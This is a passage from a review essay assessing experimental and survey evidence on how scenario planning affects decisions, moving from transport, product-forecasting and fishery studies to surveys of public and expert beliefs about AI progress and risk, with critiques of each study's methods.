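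A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned the experts at random to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of organisations in each group. The experts read a 12-page brochure about their scenario, watched a fictional newscast from November 2037 and discussed what the region would need. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments by how useful they would be in that scenario, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and answered the original questions again. They then heard the other groups' conclusions about their own scenarios, and answered the questions a third time.

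*How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) reports that experts changed 55% of their 343 judgements during the first workshop, held by the Washington State Department of Transportation. The number of judgements held with the highest level of confidence only went from 158 to 157, because 51 dropped from that level and 50 rose to it. For example, five experts became less certain that the state should invest in cargo airports, or turned against the idea, while six became highly certain that it should invest in waterways along the Columbia and Snake rivers. At the second workshop, held by an ocean port, 69% of the 285 judgements changed, but average confidence was 81% both before and after.

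Rises and falls would also be equal in number if people simply answered a little differently each time, and without a control group nobody can tell how many judgements would have changed anyway. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the scenarios mattered. The port's experts changed 288 of their 404 judgements after working with a single scenario. When the group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes favoured the investment, compared with 47% of all changes. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69% of the changes went against it, compared with 53% of all changes.

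Phadnis and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both differences, but a simple binomial test on the published counts gives about 0.01 and 0.006. Even this test treats the judgements as independent, although each expert made as many as 15. The measure is also somewhat circular, because the experts whose judgements changed had helped decide which investments counted as useful. An expert who came to favour a new railway during the discussion might have given it points and then recommended it, whatever the scenario contained.

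Experts who were certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements after using one scenario, compared with 71% for the whole group. This is partly because someone who is already certain can't become more confident. But these experts may also have dismissed a scenario that contradicted their expectations. If so, scenarios have the least effect on the people whose overconfidence planners most want to correct.

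The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios made people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts considered how to fund 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and motorway corridors. The least flexible option was to start specific projects immediately, while other options set money aside and left some choices for later.

| Funding option | Before the scenarios | After several scenarios |
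|---|---|---|
| Least flexible: start specific projects | 65% | 50% |
| Second | 15% | 15% |
| Third: give money to regions, without naming projects | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible: give money to a type of infrastructure | 7% | 11% |

The shift towards flexibility is fairly large for a single day's work. However, the experts could see on the questionnaire how flexible each option was, and after a day of discussing uncertainty they may have guessed that the organisers wanted the flexible answer. Phadnis and colleagues also could not check whether the flexible plans were better. American infrastructure was in poor condition at the time, so the half who still wanted to start building may have been right.

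### Reading too much into the latest week

The transport experts will not know for decades which investments were worthwhile. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) instead used an invented problem with a known answer. They gave 68 business students charts of weekly demand for six phones and tablets. For each product, the students forecast the next week's demand and decided how many units to make, within a total capacity of 750.

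A computer had generated the demand figures by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. One group of students saw only the charts. The others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language. A typical optimistic scenario praised a phone's features and price, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

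| Group | Average error of forecasts (units) | Expected total sales | Average chance of having enough stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 | 45% |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 | 42% |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 | 43% |

Making 125 units of each product would have led to expected sales of 696 and a 50% chance of having enough of each. Many students used less than their full capacity, but those who had read scenarios were not significantly more likely to do so. When Goodwin and colleagues replaced the students' forecasts with those of a statistical program and adjusted the production plans to match, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. The scenarios therefore worsened production decisions mainly by making the forecasts worse.

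Two opposing scenarios can make a forecast worse instead of cancelling out, because readers favour the one that fits the latest change. Suppose demand for a phone happens to fall in the last week. People generally give too much weight to the latest figure, so a student already expects weak demand. The pessimistic scenario seems to explain the fall, while the optimistic one seems out of date. The student therefore discounts the optimistic scenario and begins to see a random dip as the start of a decline. If demand had happened to rise, the same student would have favoured the optimistic scenario.

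The statistical evidence for this explanation comes from comparing each forecast with demand in the last week on the chart. For the less variable products, each unit that last-week demand was above or below the product's average moved forecasts in the same direction by about 1.06 units among students without scenarios and about 1.52 among students with them. Demand for one phone averaged about 122 units over 20 weeks but was 99 in the last. The fitted model implies a forecast of about 99 from a student who saw only the chart, and about 92 from a student who also read both scenarios.

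Goodwin and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of forecasts and did not observe which scenario the students believed. Their explanation fits the numbers well, but another is possible. Reading any text about a product might encourage people to look for a story in its chart, even if they give both scenarios equal attention.

The scenarios also did not correct the students' overconfidence. Their answers implied a standard deviation of about 5 or 6 units, whether the true figure was 12.5 or 25. Mild or strong wording made no difference either, although strong wording did affect forecasts in the later study by Önkal and colleagues, where each person began with only one scenario.

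The experiment was a hard test for scenarios, however, because the ones it used contained no information about future demand. The supplier dispute could not reduce sales, since the computer had already fixed the expected demand at 125. In a real company, such a warning might be very useful to a forecaster. The result shows that a balanced pair of uninformative scenarios can do harm, but it does not show that informative ones would.

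The students didn't notice the problem. Those who had read scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting. An organisation that judges its scenario exercises by whether people found them useful could therefore conclude that they work even when they make its decisions worse.

### Managing a fishery with scenarios or forecasts

A third approach compares scenarios with another way of presenting the same uncertainty. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose a policy for an invented fishery, using a computer tool that showed how different policies would turn out. One version of the tool organised the information as scenarios and the other as forecasts with probabilities. The Center for Research on Environmental Decisions, which ran the project, says that scientists in the exercise disagreed about basic facts, such as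 how many fish people could catch each year without depleting the stock.

Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, gave more detail in a talk that Maven's Notebook summarised in *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). Of the 79 possible combinations of policies, the researchers had identified 18 with a relatively high expected value, five of which were also robust across many futures. Both groups explored the policies in similar ways and were equally likely to find one with a high expected value. But participants with the scenario tool chose robust policies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

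Participants with the forecast tool were more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it. Only these participants had seen probabilities, and Parker said the probabilities "didn't appear to help".

This is the most encouraging of the experiments. Since the robust policies were among the 18 with a high expected value, the scenario group gained protection against bad futures and apparently gave up little expected value. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that scenarios would help, although they originally planned to count how many people found one adaptive strategy. Several of them, including Lempert, had long worked on scenario-based methods, so a replication by a more sceptical team would be valuable.

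It is less clear that choosing a robust policy was the right decision. Someone who trusted the probabilities and cared only about the average result had no reason to prefer a robust policy to another with the same expected value. Philosophers also dispute whether robustness is the right standard. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines whether policymakers facing deep uncertainty should look for policies that do well enough across many futures.

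The scenario tool also drew attention to several distinct futures and left out their probabilities, and either difference from the other tool might have caused the result. An author deciding whether to add probabilities to AI scenarios would need results from a third version that showed the same futures with a probability for each.

### Scenario planning inside organisations

Experiments with a comparison group are almost impossible inside a company, which can't make the same strategic decision twice. Much of the evidence therefore consists of success stories. Phadnis and colleagues describe a credit union (a bank owned by its customers) whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. After considering scenarios in which they could not rely on Enron for growth, its managers reduced this dependence, and the credit union survived Enron's collapse in 2001. Such cases show that scenarios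 can prompt a useful decision, but people rarely write about companies that prepared for a collapse that didn't happen.

A 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits. However, as Phadnis and colleagues note, successful companies may simply have more time and money for it.

Following up on individual decisions is more informative. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) describes a chemical producer called Alchemy, which tested its plans for Asian supply chains against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014 it was making good progress on the projects that suited most of the scenarios and suspending those that suited only one. The scenarios probably influenced what the company built. But this doesn't prove that the cancelled projects were bad, because managers may find it easier to cancel a project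 they have publicly labelled as useful in only one future.

Other organisations hardly used their scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe an American water utility whose operational managers didn't know what to do with the scenarios its planners gave them. When somebody proposed another scenario exercise ten years later, few people were interested. At a large transport company, senior staff were reluctant to show top executives their scenarios for electric lorries because these might "come across as fiction".

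Regulators can require companies to write scenarios, but cannot easily make them use the results. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Many treated the exercise as "box-ticking". Most gave few details about how they had built or used the scenarios, and only some could point to a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management. The companies' temperature assumptions varied so widely that investors could hardly compare them, which also made it easier to pick favourable futures. Some companies may have done more than they reported, but outsiders could not know. A law requiring AI companies to publish scenarios could have the same result unless it also set common assumptions and required companies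 to report which decisions had changed.

Chermack and colleagues also describe managers who rejected scenarios but may still have learned from them. In 2005 the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre would coordinate the work of private companies and international partners. Many leaders thought private human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a 2006 retreat they replaced the scenarios with their own, based on familiar destinations in space. But discussion of the coordinating role continued, and the centre later formed partnerships with industry and appointed a chief technologist. The case comes from a study co-written by someone who had spent more than three decades at NASA, and the centre might have made these changes anyway as private spaceflight became practical.

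NASA's leaders were justifiably proud of their record, and this may have been part of the problem. Derbyshire and colleagues describe an experiment in which two groups did the same task, but one saw data showing that their organisation had performed well and the other saw data showing that it had performed badly. The group shown good results was less likely to see that it needed a new strategy after conditions had changed radically. For the same reason, the leaders of a successful AI company might dismiss a scenario in which its methods stop working.

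Reviews of the wider literature are more useful for explaining why scenarios fail than for measuring how well they work. The European Environment Agency examined 52 studies of scenario planning and found that even well-made scenarios may have no influence if they contain irrelevant information, lack the support of the right people or fit poorly into the organisation. It also noted that research on the subject was scarce.

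Derbyshire and colleagues want researchers to combine case studies, which can trace how a decision changed, with experiments that isolate a possible cause. Experiments can also count against a proposed cause. Neither the transport workshops nor an experiment by Derbyshire's team supported Schoemaker's idea that scenarios widen people's ranges through the conjunction fallacy. The workshops are only weak evidence on this point because they measured confidence in a recommendation, not the width of a range.

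### Which experiments resemble decisions about AI

The three sets of experiments involved very different decisions, which probably explains much of the disagreement in their results.

| | Transport workshops | Phones and tablets | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Invited experts | Business students | People managing an invented fishery |
| Time horizon | 30 years | One week | A longer period |
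| Feedback | Colleagues' votes and reasons | None | Simulated results of each policy |
| Correct answer | None | Known in advance | Set by a computer model |
| Comparison | Same people before and after | People without scenarios | People with a forecast tool |

Among these experiments, the transport workshops are the closest to most decisions about AI policy. Officials deciding whether to build a national computing centre, for example, also consult experts with different interests, commit money for years and have no correct answer to check against. The workshops suggest that the choice of scenarios would affect the experts' advice. If the centre looks useful in a scenario of rapid progress and wasteful in one of stagnation, experts who study only the first will probably favour it more. Officials should therefore ask which scenarios each adviser has read, and have all of them consider the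 same set.

The fishery also resembles AI policy in that scientists disagreed about basic facts and some policies did well whichever side was right. But participants in the experiment could see how each policy would perform in each future, because a computer model calculated the results. Officials have no such model for AI, so they would have to judge for themselves which policies were robust. The experiment doesn't show whether people can do this well.

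Short-term investment in AI is more like the phones and tablets. An investor who read a bull and a bear case just after chip shares fell in October 2026 might have taken the fall to confirm the bear case and discounted the bull case. One precaution is to write down a forecast based on the long-run record before reading either case. Goodwin and colleagues also suggest giving the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to separate groups.

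The comparison is weaker for AI because demand for the phones had no trend, while AI capabilities have improved strongly over time. When a series has no trend, the latest figure is almost no help in predicting the next one, but a new AI result may be a real sign of faster progress. Someone who ignored it to avoid overreacting could underreact instead. A forecaster should check how much such results usually vary and whether several independent tests show the same change.

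None of the experiments tested people who use scenarios repeatedly and see how their decisions turn out. Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge that regular use, as at Shell, might have a different effect from a single workshop. A government or an AI company could test this by recording which scenarios influenced a decision and reviewing the decision every year, although it would learn much less about rare disasters than about sales or technical progress.

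The transport experts' shift towards flexible plans may not suit every decision about AI either. An agency can usually postpone a new road for a few years at a modest cost. Schoemaker and Phadnis accept that some large commitments, such as a chip factory costing more than $10 billion, cannot be divided, and they recommend using scenarios to examine the risks and returns of the whole investment. Protecting AI models against theft poses a similar problem, because a government that waits until a rival has stolen a model has lost its most useful option, which is to prevent the theft.

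## Experiments and surveys about AI futures

Most of the experiments above concerned subjects such as elections, phone sales and freezing alpacas, so they can only suggest how people read AI scenarios. Fewer researchers have used stories, warnings and arguments about AI itself, and they have usually measured worry rather than probability. Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of *AI 2027*, or a randomised comparison of one-ending and two-ending versions of any AI scenario. There is more evidence on how experts divide probability among several defined AI futures, which is a related task.

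### One victim or many

In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story came in two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the size of the problem. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them for consistency. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

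Every story raised concern, but stories about one victim raised it more. Participants also found those stories more vivid, and a mediation analysis (a statistical test of whether one variable explains the effect of another) suggested that vividness accounted for the difference. The analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because the researchers controlled which story people read but not how vivid they found it. Someone alarmed for another reason might have called the story vivid afterwards.

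The most compelling story described the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was set in an invented future, while the others came from news reports, so fictional stories about AI can worry people too. But this story may have been the most compelling only because a nerve agent is deadlier than a deepfake. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, almost everyone dies, but the story doesn't follow any one victim closely. The later scenario with competing AIs includes the deaths of four hospital patients, which might affect some readers more than the billions of deaths in *AI 2027*.

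*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice to campaigners, based partly on a test of messages with 1,063 people. It argues that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to relate extinction to their own lives, and that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. One co-author works at the Centre for Future Generations, which publishes AI scenarios. The team was looking for messages that would mobilise the public, which may not make anyone's forecast more accurate.

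### Does a distant danger crowd out a near one?

Critics often say that stories about AI takeover distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants who had just seen dramatic warnings about AI remained very concerned about its present problems.

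The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes described the existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results. Any bias the researchers had was probably against the narrative that their results defended.

The probabilities of alternative futures must add up to 100%, so a reader who decides that an AI takeover is more likely must lower the probability of some other future. The same reader can become more worried about takeover without becoming less worried about misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi's result is therefore reassuring about public attention, but it does not show whether people who read several frightening scenarios end up with consistent probabilities. There is reason to doubt that they do, because Tetlock's political experts gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

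Survey respondents can also express concern about one risk without giving up concern about another. Governments have limited budgets and parliaments have limited time, so stories about AI takeover could still displace their work on present harms, even if no individual reader cares less about those harms.

### Moving the date

Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested how people respond to different predicted dates, one of the main ways AI scenarios differ. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group received no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry, and said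 which policies they supported.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports small effects. The date hardly affected people's support for retraining workers or for a universal basic income, and did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses. Together, the three groups given dates were modestly more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but only the 2060 date significantly raised people's worry about losing a job. That is hard to reconcile with UC Merced's description of people as slightly more anxious when the timeline was shorter. The differences between the three dates are probably too small to rank them reliably.

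Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than the earlier dates. If so, setting a scenario sooner to make it feel urgent could make readers less likely to believe it. The *AI 2027* team took this risk by setting its story in the modal year.

Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn", but participants had already seen a year of news about ChatGPT, and a paragraph reporting what experts think gave them little reason to change their minds. Doubting the 2026 date was also reasonable. In October 2026, Georgieva still wrote that AI had had no apparent effect on the overall job market. A long scenario explaining how AI would replace particular workers might influence readers more than a date, but this experiment didn't test one.

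Short messages can have larger effects when the audience controls the decision. In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American and British managers to watch a video about AI improving productivity, a video about AI displacing workers, or an unrelated video. The displacement video reduced managers' intentions to adopt and promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average manager who saw it would have weaker intentions than about two-thirds of those who saw the unrelated video. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, although it made managers who knew little about AI more willing to promote it.

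A bear case may therefore influence managers more than a bull case. But both videos summarised existing evidence, and the managers reported only what they intended to do.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

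People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change for most people, because 54 of the 89 kept the same answer, while 29 moved up and six moved down. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose by about six percentage points.

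| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers seem to have changed their views most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Some people may have realised during the talk how little they had known, and they would likely also have changed their minds. The fall among experts is even less certain because it comes from only two people.

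There was no control group, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed after an hour on another subject, or after a talk by an opponent of Soares. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that a talk arguing that the risk was high may have pressured people to give higher answers. They also calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely under the best-fitting share of upward moves than if upward and downward moves were equally likely. This ratio is strong evidence that the rise was not random, but it can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of social pressure. It also somewhat overstates the evidence, because they chose the best-fitting share after seeing the data.

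The audience was also unusual. Its median answer before the talk was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. About 180 people attended, 129 answered the first survey, and 40 of those did not answer the second. If sceptics were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results would underrepresent them.

The question also required the audience to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded by outside intervention, an assumption that was not in the researchers' 2023 survey. Anyone who expected governments to intervene may have had a lower overall probability than the one they reported.

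Average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though Kestin had raised objections throughout the conversation. People who moved toward a higher probability also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sense of greater clarity. Kuhn and Sniezek's conflicting scenarios also raised confidence.

### The experiment nobody has run

A survey of about 570 people by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, may be the closest thing to a test of how readers respond to one ending versus two. According to *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary from PulseAugur, people who saw counterarguments alongside arguments for AI risk lowered their probability of an existential catastrophe more often than they raised it. Without the counterarguments, people were slightly more likely to raise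 it, by an average of 1.3%. The answer format (text box, slider or buttons) affected both people's initial estimates and how much they changed them.

These results concern arguments and counterarguments rather than stories with hopeful endings. A reader can accept every step of the slowdown ending in *AI 2027* and still think the race ending is more likely. In a pilot with 42 people from an online forum's chat channel, those who first read a crisis scenario about Chinese AI rated cooperation between the United States and China as somewhat more likely, but the sample was far too small to rely on.

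A proper test would randomly assign people to read the race ending, the slowdown ending, both or neither. Everyone would then estimate the probability of losing control of AI, overall and after each vote. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference to detect)²

If estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and the researchers wanted to detect a difference of five points, they would need 400 people in each of the four groups, or 1,600 in all. Menon and Zhang recruited more people than that. The main difficulty is that *AI 2027* is long, and many participants would stop reading before the end. Those who finished might be the ones who found the story convincing, so researchers would also have to collect estimates from those who stopped.

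They should also report how far the answers spread out, because the average could hide opposite changes.

### Dividing probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress

Expert surveys avoid some of these difficulties because their scenarios are short and researchers can define them exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year series of monthly surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work at AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

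LEAP also surveys the general public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Sarma and colleagues point out in their review of AI forecasting that asking the same people repeatedly helps researchers distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

The panel's first survey described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
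|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Laboratories that run themselves make rapid advances in solar cells | Shortens years of research to months or days |
| Programming | Handles about half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Handles almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Surpasses all freelance software engineers |
| Robots | Unload a dishwasher slowly in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Help in any home or factory |

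The scenarios describe what AI can do at roughly the cost and reliability of a human professional, not how widely people use it, so law or custom could keep capable systems out of most workplaces even in the rapid scenario. The panel also told respondents that progress might be slow in some areas and rapid in others, and asked them to choose the scenario that matched best overall.

According to the announcement *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, leaving 49% for the moderate one. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) presented the same three scenarios to other groups between October 2025 and February 2026.

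| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The economists expected slower progress than the LEAP experts did, but the two groups were different people, so the table does not show that expectations fell. The table also leaves out large disagreements within each group. Among the AI specialists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, the middle half of answers for the slow scenario ranged from about 17% to 60%.

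### When a percentage is not a probability

LEAP asked its experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported the answers as probabilities, but titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that a scenario's expected share of the panel can be very different from its probability.

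Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 85% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% of the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. The average share of votes for "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

This is the expert's best answer if the panel scores forecasts by squared error, as LEAP does. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share of votes in the more likely case. An expert with the same belief could therefore answer 20%, 23% or 35%, depending on the scoring rule and whether they noticed what the question asked.

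Many experts probably didn't notice whether the question asked for a vote share or a probability. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody can now tell which respondents gave which kind of answer.

The institute corrected its report but defended the design, arguing that experts in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives a definite result for scoring forecasts. It also argued that the error did not affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that it concerned only one of 18 questions. titotal would ask experts directly for the probability of each scenario, then add a separate question about the panel's vote. This seems better because it would show both what experts believe and how well they predict a result that can be checked.

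### Would a different list give different answers?

Bouchard also objects, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025), that the slow scenario already includes substantial progress and that respondents had no option in which AI stagnated. Someone who expected stagnation had to choose "slow", and the list of options may have persuaded others that the slow scenario was the least progress they should expect. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario's capabilities by 2030 at well below 0.1%.

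That figure now looks far too low for programming. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is roughly what the slow scenario requires. The household robots are less certain. Bouchard notes that in 2025 the Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was 2032.

The objection to the method does not depend on whether Bouchard's own forecast was right. A LEAP author replied that "best matching" covers progress slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and that a longer list would tire respondents and worsen their answers. Some panellists had also told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened. With that much disagreement about the present, no starting point will seem neutral to everyone.

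The number of scenarios could affect respondents' forecasts through partition dependence, the tendency to shift probabilities toward an equal share for each listed option. If the institute split the slow scenario into "stagnation" and "slow", equal shares would give the two a combined 50%, up from 33% for the single scenario. A respondent who gave equal shares a weight of 0.2 would then assign the two scenarios about three percentage points more than the original one.

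Respondents do not appear to have simply given each scenario a third, since economists gave the rapid scenario only 14%. The public's averages were closer to equal shares than those of economists or superforecasters. This could be because people who know less rely more on the list of scenarios, or because members of the public were more uncertain.

The order of the scenarios may matter too, but shuffling them would not remove the effect, because the names "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" already put one in the middle. LEAP's experts and the economists both gave the moderate scenario almost half of the probability, which fits Wack's warning about middle scenarios but could also be what they believed. Superforecasters favoured the slow scenario. Researchers could test whether people are drawn to the middle by giving half of a panel the usual list and the other half a list running from stagnation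 to today's moderate scenario. If they are, the slow scenario would get a higher probability in the second list, where it is in the middle.

Other surveys show how large such effects can be. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people. The median date was 2047 when the question was about all tasks and 2116 when it was about automating all occupations. An occupation may be more than a list of tasks, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap.

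Bouchard also cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times lower. LEAP's author replied that the gap reflects the special difficulty of stating very small probabilities, so wording should matter less for scenarios with a 20% or 40% chance, and added that LEAP was testing how far its own results depend on wording.

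### What changed between surveys

In the spring of 2026, the panel again answered a question from its first survey about AI's effect on society by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. On this scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It rose more for superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89, and hardly changed for the public, from 7.18 to 7.25.

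Although these averages don't show it, about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The survey's published highlights do not include a new split among slow, moderate and rapid progress, so readers can't tell from them whether the original 23% for rapid progress has risen.

The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. If that happened, the median expert saw a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and a 20% chance by 2039. Readers who overlook the condition can easily mistake 2050 for the date by which experts see an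 even chance of AGI.

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the panel's first survey, in which the average expert gave 23% to a scenario where AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030, nine years earlier. A few high answers may partly explain the difference, since they raise an average but not a median. A scenario can also be the "best match" without AI having every capability it describes, and many experts were predicting votes. Still, quoting only one of these figures would give a very different impression of the panel's beliefs from quoting only the other.

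### What economists expect in each scenario

Karger and colleagues asked respondents for economic forecasts under each scenario as well as overall. This separates disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy, which people often confuse. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth in the United States in the five years before 2050.

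| Group | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% |

In the rapid scenario, economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, around ten million jobs, to AI. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. These would be large changes, but the United States has seen comparable growth rates and inequality before.

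The economists' overall forecast is low partly because they gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance. If one treats their medians as averages, growth in the other two scenarios must be about 2.3%:

0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × 2.3% = 2.5%

An economist who raised the chance of rapid progress to 50% would still forecast growth of only about 2.9%. One who kept the chance at 14% but expected growth of 18% in the rapid scenario would forecast about 4.5% overall. In this example, the forecast depends more on the expected effect of AI on the economy than on the expected pace of progress.

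Karger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the whole survey. They attribute most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes to different views of what highly capable AI would do, rather than how soon it will arrive. This contradicts an argument they credit to Cunningham, that forecasters largely agree on the economics and disagree about capabilities.

However, the rapid scenario has no upper limit. It is the best match both for AI that narrowly outperforms freelance programmers and for the superintelligence in *AI 2027*. Two economists could give very different growth rates because they imagined different systems, and the analysis would count this as disagreement about economics. The AI that Lifland and colleagues think may arrive before 2028 would fall within this scenario. A survey for people who expect such AI would need to split the scenario into at least two.

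The sample is another limitation. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region but could not adjust for interest in AI, which may have made people more willing to take part.

Economists and the public gave fairly similar probabilities to the three scenarios but disagreed about policy. Only 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee and 37% supported a universal basic income, while the public supported both kinds of programme. Together with Menon and Zhang's results, this suggests that policy views depend on much more than when people expect powerful AI to arrive.

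### The same scenario as a hope and a danger

LEAP has since asked for forecasts conditional on slow and rapid AI progress. One survey covered global catastrophes, defined as events in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gives a catastrophe caused by AI a 2% chance by 2100 if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The rapid-progress forecast is also five times the slow-progress one for 2050 (5% and 1%), but more than twelve times for 2030 (1% and 0.08%). Experts also expected reported cybercrime losses in the United States to reach $70 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow.

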